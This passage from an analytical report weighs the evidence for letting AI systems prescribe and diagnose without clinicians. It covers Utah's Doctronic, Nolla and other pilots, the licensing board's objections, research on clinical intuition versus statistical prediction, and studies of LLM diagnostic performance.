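The 97% is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. No one knows how many of the first doctor's approvals a second doctor would have questioned.

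Utah reported in slides for its medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91%, since no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. But agreement is also weak evidence that a decision was right. The second doctor usually thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information, and the data cannot show which of them was right.

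The results have other limits. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have no way of noticing if it failed to ask about a symptom. Agreement between a doctor and the AI also doesn't show that a renewal was safe, because both can approve one that later harms the patient.

The state saw the AI's caution as a good sign. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time, whereas a bad renewal can injure someone. But an unnecessary escalation also delays a patient who may be running out of pills. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the 91% agreement rate will apply only to the older version, and the company will need to measure agreement again.

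After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. This is encouraging, but doctors were checking every renewal, and a bad renewal may take longer than three months to cause visible harm. An outside security test also found potential weaknesses that hostile users might exploit, though the office judged that safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical patients.

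The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, points to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medicines. He estimates that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals could help with only part of that 30%, and the pilot has not yet shown that they do.

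The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while the pilot covered long-term drugs. Nothing in the pilot supports Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

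### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

The board complained that it had heard about the pilot only after the system was live. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and prompted many changes, but it did not claim to have consulted the board before launch. The board seems to have been right that the timing mattered. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized some of the drugs on the list, and the state later removed two that the reviewers had let through before launch. One was flecainide, which treats abnormal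 heart rhythms but can also cause them. The other was butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming and is used in some headache pills.

The board mainly argued that a refill is a clinical decision. A doctor can use it to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or a new interaction, and check that the drug still works. The board warned that without this review, patients may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. The state replied that the AI asks about side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals.

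This deals with side effects better than with outdated treatment. A patient who feels fine on a second-best drug gives the AI little reason to escalate, and the AI cannot switch the drug itself. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors also use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for other checks. But a doctor working through a long queue of refill requests may do no better than the AI, so the board's argument is strongest if the AI is compared with a careful doctor.

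The board also suggested that financial motives had overridden safety. The state replied that it had no financial interest in the outcome. Doctronic did have one, since it was charging $4 per renewal and hopes to add more drugs. It also employs or contracts the doctors who produced the agreement figures.

The state argued that suspending the pilot was unnecessary because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't justify letting the pilot advance, because physicians would then no longer review every renewal. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

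### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI did not have to see a patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient has been getting, but not why a doctor chose them or what has happened since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a full record could reveal worsening kidney test results, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder would matter for someone taking an antidepressant, and the patient might not mention it.

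The office argued in its defence that doctors and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without the full record. Telehealth doctors do it for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The office admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does.

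The office considered three options:

- **Require the record.** The AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a clinician.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend retrieving the record or booking the appointment, and ask patients who declined to give a reason.
- **Change nothing.**

It recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement, partly because a requirement would make access harder for people without a primary care provider, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah. This argument is weaker than it looks, because those people could still have used the service after a free video appointment.

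The office also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the record would add little. But in the same memo, it lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salts. For blood thinners, it proposes that patients answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor at about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file. These precautions are sensible, but they undercut the claim that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter.

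Like the PHTI workshop, the office compared AI with the care people get now. By that standard, Doctronic may be no worse than a hurried doctor who doesn't read the patient's record, but a patient with failing kidneys is still better off if someone reads it.

### Two national organizations

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed suspension in May. It wanted every renewal to remain attributable to a clinician who had meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances, and it asked for proof of that review, such as records of when doctors overrode the AI. It also wanted clear disclosure to patients, records preserved for investigators, and coordination with federal regulators. It believed that an office with expertise in technology should defer to the medical board on medical questions.

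The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June and was more open to autonomy. It opposed unreviewed renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, with appropriate physician oversight. The ACP did not consider agreement rates alone to be enough, and wanted evaluators to look for serious problems that the AI misses, medication errors, and worse results among historically underserved patients.

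Both organizations warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If Doctronic's reviewers were inclined to approve whatever the AI recommended, the 91% overstates how good the AI is. Requiring doctors to approve renewals would also protect patients less than Public Citizen hopes if doctors tend to approve them without much scrutiny. Public Citizen's demand for records of overrides is useful because without them nobody could tell whether the doctors were really checking.

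### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October 2026, Utah extended the experiment from renewals to first prescriptions. Adults with acne can now scan their faces and enter their medical history in an app from Nolla Health. The software scores the acne and picks a treatment from a list of eight topical medicines, such as creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

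Nolla's software has a bigger task than Doctronic's because it must assess the condition and choose the treatment, whereas for a renewal, a doctor has already done both. But the stakes are much lower. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah has allowed more autonomy where mistakes are less harmful, which is a sensible order for testing these systems.

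Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports 500 patients and daily reviews for the middle stage.) A severe adverse event would pause autonomous prescribing and bring back full review.

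According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are cases the software must not handle alone. This standard is better than an agreement rate alone, which would count choosing a slightly different cream and prescribing to a pregnant woman as equal disagreements. But few of the first 100 patients may trigger a hard stop, so a perfect record might be only weak evidence that the software reliably catches them.

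| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | 95%, with no missed hard stops |

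Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the prescription reviews. That should make its results more credible than Doctronic's. John Whyte of the AMA still objected that AI should not practise medicine by itself, and doubted that it could meet the standards expected of humans.

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will handle refills for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use women's answers to a questionnaire to diagnose conditions such as urinary incontinence and write home exercise plans for the pelvic floor. Clinicians will review the output of both systems before patients receive it, at least initially, and neither company can reduce that review without the state's written approval.

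Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and that federal law may not allow an AI to prescribe at all. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

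By early November 2026, Utah had apparently not announced that any pilot had moved beyond prior review of every case. The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not started when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on 8 October. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October, and any extension required a new decision by the state. Utah had begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, but no findings appear to have been published.

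## Is clinical intuition better than statistical prediction?

Utah judges its pilots of AI prescribing largely by how often doctors agree with the AI, which is a good test only if the doctors are usually right. Psychologists have been comparing experts' judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. But removing the clinician could still make decisions worse if clinicians notice things that a formula can't account for.

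In clinical prediction, an expert looks over the facts and forms an overall impression. In mechanical (or statistical) prediction, a fixed procedure turns the facts into an answer. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count any equation or algorithm as mechanical. The procedure can be as simple as giving one point for each of four symptoms and testing everyone who scores two or more.

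### The evidence for formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the argument with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians, mostly psychologists, and formulas predicted outcomes such as violent behaviour or success in education. The formulas matched or beat the clinicians in nearly every study. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

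Dawes, Faust and Meehl came to the same conclusion in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when there were nearly 100 such studies. For a fair comparison, they required that the clinician and the formula use the same facts and that researchers test the formula on new patients, because a formula fits the patients whose data produced it better than it fits others.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compares the accuracy of the two methods across 136 studies of human health and behaviour, with the results converted to a common scale. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 63 studies and roughly equal in 65, while clinicians were clearly better in 8. Some of the widest gaps were in medical tasks, including diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

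Grove and Meehl looked for what the eight exceptions had in common, hoping to learn where clinicians excel, but found no shared field or profession. Their best guess was that the exceptions came from a mixture of chance and the extra information clinicians had received in those studies. Extra information did not always help, though, since clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview with the patient.

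Statistical prediction's average advantage of 10% is modest, and in nearly half of the studies neither method was clearly better. Where clinicians are scarce, equal accuracy is still a reason to use a formula, since it costs almost nothing to run. But when researchers give the clinician and the formula the same file, they learn how well people combine facts, not what a doctor would have noticed at the bedside.

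### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

The main reason is consistency. A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, whereas experts often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. A doctor may take weight loss more seriously the day after diagnosing a cancer, and less seriously at the end of a night shift.

Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best reproduced that person's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Its only advantage was that it applied the clinician's own policy consistently.

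Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Split a clinician's judgement into a part that a formula can reproduce and a leftover part, and measure accuracy by correlation with the outcome, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. If the leftover part is pure noise, then:

*clinician's accuracy = formula's accuracy × correlation between clinician and formula*

If the formula's accuracy is 0.50, the clinician's judgements correlate 0.80 with the formula, and the rest of those judgements is noise, the clinician's accuracy is 0.40. But the rest may include something true that the clinician noticed and the formula lacks, and enough of that would make the clinician more accurate than the formula. Goldberg's clinicians had little chance to notice anything extra because they saw only test scores.

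People also seem to be better at noticing facts than at combining them, a conclusion that Kuncel (2013) draws from several earlier reviews. For example, in Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, pathologists rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating barely predicted how long the patient would live, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

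Kahneman and Klein don't think any of this makes experts foolish. In their view, formulas do best where the clues are weak, because they can detect a faint pattern and apply it consistently. Even then, formulas are often wrong, but less often than people are. Formulas also do better than people at the opposite extreme, where the answer is nearly always obvious and people eventually stop paying attention. For cases between those extremes, Kahneman and Klein know of no study in Meehl's tradition in which clinicians missed a strong, reliable clue that the formula used.

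A formula also works only if its designers have a good list of variables, a measurable outcome and many similar past cases, and if conditions stay much the same afterwards. A new drug or virus can suddenly make it obsolete. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, which means monitoring its performance rather than approving every decision.

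The consistency argument applies less directly to LLMs. An LLM can give different answers to the same case when the wording changes, and sometimes even when it stays the same. Its developer has to demonstrate the consistency that a points score has automatically.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best reason for overruling a formula, which is that someone may know a rare fact missing from its data. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then a colleague learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but the prediction is now obviously wrong. In a medical "broken-leg case", software might recommend an anti-clotting drug for a man who has just told the nurse that he vomited blood this morning.

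The example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is nearly certain, which is true of few facts. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out. To bring those odds down to even, a new fact has to be nine times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but looking tired at lunch almost certainly doesn't, even if it makes the colleague sure that he'll stay in.

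To improve on a formula, a clinician's overrides must also be right more often than wrong. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a clinician reverses 20 of its answers. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the clinician improves the total only if more than 10 of those 20 answers were mistakes. Reversing answers at random would correct about 4 and spoil about 16. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more answers than they correct. They thought that clinicians might do better than the formula if they overruled it less often, but nobody had tested this properly. Clinicians' excessive overruling may partly reflect algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is known to be more accurate.

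This way of counting treats all mistakes as equal, but in life-critical decisions some mistakes do more harm than others. If a doctor overrules a formula to order blood tests for 20 children and finds one with meningitis, the doctor is counted as wrong 19 times, even though finding that case was well worth the 19 other tests. Letting clinicians add a precaution is therefore easier to justify than letting them cancel a warning.

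### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for studying its successes, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed that expert intuition is a kind of recognition, in which something about a new case reminds the expert of what they learned from old ones. They concluded that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues about what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice at reading those clues, with quick, clear feedback.

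An anaesthetist meets both conditions for much of her work. If she gives too much of a drug, the patient's blood pressure may fall within minutes, and she then sees whether her remedy works. She gets feedback like this over thousands of operations.

By comparison, an emergency physician who sends home a man with chest pain may never hear that the patient had a heart attack two days later, because the patient may go to another hospital or die at home. After many years, the physician will remember sending home hundreds of patients who, as far as he knows, came to no harm. He will have grown more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. There may be good clues to heart attacks, but he has had little opportunity to learn them.

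Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he made his predictions come true by infecting the patients.

The same person can satisfy the two conditions for one task and not for another. An anaesthetist might be excellent at keeping a patient stable but poor at predicting who will still be in pain six months later. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is normal. They also warn that the limits of someone's expertise can't be judged from their confidence, because a baseless intuition feels the same as a sound one. A hospital would therefore need to know what feedback a doctor has had on a particular task before relying on the doctor's years of experience.

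### What doctors and nurses notice

Serious infection in children is a hard test of intuition, because early meningitis or sepsis can look like an ordinary viral illness. Ann Van den Bruel, a doctor who studies these infections, told the University of Oxford that doctors now have less experience of them because vaccination has made them so rare.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied 3,890 sick children who saw family doctors or community paediatricians in Flanders (*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, 2012). Before seeing any further test results, the doctors recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why. Twenty-one of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection.

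The doctors' examination had suggested that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of them turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of these children, including two of the six. Acting on it could have caught two missed cases, with 44 false alarms. About 1 in 23 of the children who prompted a gut feeling had a serious infection, compared with about 1 in 560 of the whole group. The extra false alarms seem acceptable if each means a second opinion and not a night in hospital. But the estimate rests on only six missed cases, and the confidence interval for the share that acting on gut feeling would catch runs from 4% to 100%.

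Identifiable signs triggered much of the gut feeling. The strongest influence apart from the child's own condition was a parent's worry that this illness was different from earlier ones, which software could easily ask about. Drowsiness, a child who didn't laugh, and odd breathing also mattered, but are harder to detect by text message. More experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors. This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions if most doctors see too few serious infections to learn from them.

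A larger English study was less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. Those children were more than twice as likely as the others to be admitted to hospital within 30 days (1.8% compared with 0.7%). But once the researchers adjusted for recorded facts, such as wheezing and skin that pulled in around the ribs as the child breathed, gut feeling added nothing they could detect. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89), where 1 means no difference.

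The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Clinicians in England reported gut feelings about many children who were plainly ill, whereas the Flemish result concerns children who had seemed fine. Turnbull and colleagues also found no clear link between gut feelings and admission among children who seemed only mildly ill, but there were just 242 of these children and the estimate was very uncertain. Treatment may also have made some correct gut feelings look wrong. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and to 26% of the rest, and if the drugs kept a child out of hospital, the gut feeling would count as a false alarm. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections.

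A doctor's intuition may be more informative when it suggests a minor illness than when it suggests a serious one. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* (2019) found that gut feeling was of limited use for predicting serious infection, especially among trainees, but that a doctor's sense that the child had a minor illness helped to predict that there was no serious infection.

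Researchers can sometimes identify the cues behind a clinician's hunch and teach them to others. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses detailed questions about particular babies, then built a course to teach the cues to new nurses. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Software may also be able to learn to measure cues that can be taught this way.

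Another approach is to let the formula combine the clinician's unexplained hunch with other facts. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that flags a sick child if the clinician has a gut feeling, or if the child is short of breath, has a temperature above 39.5°C, or is between 1 and 2½ years old and has diarrhoea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. Among 1,000 children, five of whom have a serious infection, it would probably flag all five, along with about 130 others.

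A hospital warning system called CONCERN does something similar with nurses. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain of Clinical Expertise* reports that nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on him more often and add comments to his record, but that other staff rarely look at those comments. CONCERN detects such charting patterns and turns them into a risk score that the whole team can see. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System* is the protocol for a randomized trial of the system at two sites. Across roughly 60,000 hospital stays in the trial, patients in units with CONCERN had about a one-third lower risk of death than patients under usual care, according to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025).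 Unplanned transfers to intensive care went up by about a quarter, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

Both sides can cite CONCERN as evidence. The software found valuable information that busy staff had overlooked, but that information was the nurses' worry, which a hospital would lose if it replaced its nurses' rounds with sensors.

### The patients nobody tested

Evidence from emergency departments is less favorable to clinicians. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients would turn out to have a blocked heart artery if tested, then compared its predictions with doctors' testing decisions. The doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests rarely found a blockage. They also failed to test many patients whom the model rated as high-risk, some of whom went on to have heart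 attacks or die. Telling doctors to test more, or to test less, would have fixed only one of these errors. The doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to put too much weight on obvious signs such as chest pain.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether doctors skipped the test because they saw something reassuring that was not in the record. They followed the untested patients, and the high-risk ones did too badly afterwards for the doctors' decisions to have been sound. They also compared patients across shifts, because doctors test more on some shifts than on others and which shift a patient gets is largely luck. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better.

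They needed these checks because the data contain outcomes only for the people chosen for testing, a problem called selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people come in with chest pain. Doctors test the 200 who look worst and find a blocked artery in 20 of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 have one.

If a developer trains a model on the 200 tested patients alone, it will predict a blockage in about one patient in ten. If the doctors chose well whom to test, perhaps because they noticed a grey face or a cold sweat that nobody wrote down, the model will greatly overestimate the risk for the other 800.

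If the developer instead counts the 800 as healthy, the model will learn to miss the same cases the doctors missed. If doctors tend to overlook heart attacks in women who have nausea but no chest pain, the data will show almost no heart attacks among such women, and the model will send them home too. The hospital figures for DERM have the same gap, because they cover only biopsied skin lesions.

Treatment also distorts the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the records, but only because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A system that decided alone might have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

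Developers can reduce the problem by following untested patients for long enough to see who becomes ill. If the test is cheap and safe, they can also offer it to a random sample of people whom neither the doctor nor the model would have selected. Without such checks, a model can score well on past records by repeating doctors' mistakes.

### How to find out whether the clinician adds anything

For any particular kind of decision, researchers can measure whether the clinician's extra information improves on the model's prediction. Clinicians write down their own estimate of each patient's risk before they see the model's. Researchers then find out what happened to every patient, including those whom nobody tested, and fit an equation such as:

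*log-odds of the outcome = a + b × model's estimate + c × clinician's estimate*

If *c* is clearly above zero, the clinician's estimate contains information that the model's lacks, and using both should give better predictions for new patients. If *c* is close to zero and the study is large enough to rule out a useful effect, the clinician adds nothing to the prediction. Turnbull and colleagues ran a similar test using recorded symptoms and signs instead of a model's estimate, but their study had too few hospital admissions to rule out a modest benefit.

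Even a large *c* wouldn't show that the clinician should have the final say. The extra information also has to change what happens to enough patients and prevent more harm than the additional false alarms cause. Even then, the best way to use it may be to feed it into the formula, as the Flemish rule does with gut feeling, rather than to give the clinician a veto. Doctors who work with an AI do not always do better than the AI alone.

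The result also depends on who produced the model's data. A model may look as good as a doctor when it reads notes by a doctor who has already asked the right questions and recorded that the patient looks grey. A hospital that plans to remove the clinician needs to test the model on the information that will be available without one.

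## How well do today's AI systems handle patients on their own?

LLMs now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than most doctors who have attempted the same cases. Researchers know much less about how well LLMs would handle real patients without a clinician. Even Emanuel and Khosla, who cite many of the results below to argue for autonomous AI, concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

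### Published cases

Some of the widest performance gaps between AI and doctors come from Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, software that makes one LLM play five doctors discussing a case. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for contrary evidence, one watches the cost and one checks for errors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LLMs diagnose patients, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The LLM being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A second LLM, which has the full case file, supplies the answers and makes up a plausible result for any test the file doesn't mention. A third LLM grades the final diagnosis.

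Twenty-one generalist doctors from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 newest cases and got 19.9% right. The orchestrator, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% right across the full set and did at least as well on those 56. But the researchers told the doctors not to use search engines or any other outside resource, because the answers were online. The doctors also couldn't consult colleagues, and they spent an average of only 12 minutes on each case, though the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty.

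A newer version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, partly answers this objection. Doctors got about 22% right without references and 36% with them, compared with 83% for the AI (Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*). References therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The newer version also added 325 emergency department cases (International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026)), on which the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The doctors were still generalists working alone (Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026)), whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists.

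Most of the AI's accuracy came from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9% of the complex cases right without the orchestrator. Adding the orchestrator raised that by only about four percentage points, though it cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to around $5,400 a case.

These scores are weak evidence of how the AI would perform in an ordinary clinic. Every patient in the journal's cases had a real disease, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Software that flagged every headache as a possible rare cancer might do well on such a test but cause a great deal of harm in a family practice. The test also supplies any examination finding the AI requests, correctly and in clinical language. In a clinic, somebody has to feel the patient's abdomen to find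 out whether the spleen is enlarged.

### Real emergency records

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) came a step closer to real care. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, from September and December 2024. OpenAI had released much newer models by the time *Science* published the final version in April 2026.

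Most of the experiments used written cases. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and put it first in 52%. Mint's *AI is now outperforming human doctors in the emergency room diagnoses* reports that the model's median score on five cases about treatment decisions was 89% in the published version, compared with about 34% for doctors using ordinary resources. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study.

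Another written test is more relevant to life-critical decisions. The researchers measured what share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model listed using only the information available on arrival. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly better than the doctors' result. With only 18 such cases, this isn't good evidence that the model and the doctors were equally safe, but it is much less impressive than the headline scores.

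The final experiment used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses based on the record as it stood at three points. Two other doctors scored the suggestions without knowing which came from the AI. The table gives the share of cases in which the model and each of the first two doctors found the exact diagnosis or something very close.

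| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By the time they were admitted, its lead was two patients out of 76, which could easily be luck.

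Fortune (2026) reports that the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency physicians. They saw only the text of the record, which made the comparison fair to both sides but excluded what doctors learn by looking at a patient. The AI still relied on notes that staff had taken. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said the AI would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

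Diagnosis is also only part of emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mainly have to decide who needs treatment first, what to do immediately, and whether a patient can go home. The experiment didn't test those decisions, which a doctor can make well without knowing the diagnosis.

### Conversations with actors and ordinary people

An AI that works alone has to get the facts from the patient. Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM system, to do this. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients had one text conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and specialist doctors then rated both conversations.

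Emanuel and Khosla cite the later count of 159 scenarios. According to Medical Economics, the doctors who assessed the conversations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the primary care doctors. For taking a medical history, the figures were 85% and 50%.

Text chat favours an LLM, since doctors normally talk to patients and can see if they look ill. Actors are also unusually easy to interview, because they have learned the facts of the case and don't forget which pills they take or hide how much they drink.

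People without that preparation benefit much less from an LLM. In a trial led by University of Oxford researchers and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, about 1,300 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three LLMs from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

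The LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full descriptions. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to act on the LLM's correct suggestions.

The trial shows how poorly scores on written cases can predict results when members of the public supply the facts. It leaves open whether an LLM can interview patients, because its users had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot, whereas AMIE leads the conversation and asks for missing information.

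Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, judges the urgency of a case. They used 60 written scenarios with variations that produced 960 answers. In about half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors considered necessary. It recognized obvious emergencies such as a stroke, but it sometimes advised waiting a day or two to seek care for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within that time. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and made some deliberately hard, so the error rate among real users could be higher or lower.

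Such a mistake matters more for a consumer chatbot than for a hospital tool because a clinician may never hear about the case. Infobae reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said Copilot and Bing receive 50 million health questions a day. Most are surely not about emergencies, but even a small proportion would involve many people.

### Virtual urgent care

The next study used real patients, but doctors made the decisions. Patients answer about 25 questions from K Health's software, which also uses their medical records. If its confidence is high enough, the software recommends a diagnosis and treatment before a doctor sees the patient by video. In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a comparison of the software's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the physician Arman Shahriar examined how the researchers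 made the comparison.

The researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept 733 that were for common complaints, such as coughs and urinary symptoms. They then removed 94 with incomplete records. In 133 of the remaining 639 visits, about a fifth, the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything. The researchers excluded those visits and another 45 handled by non-physicians, which left 461.

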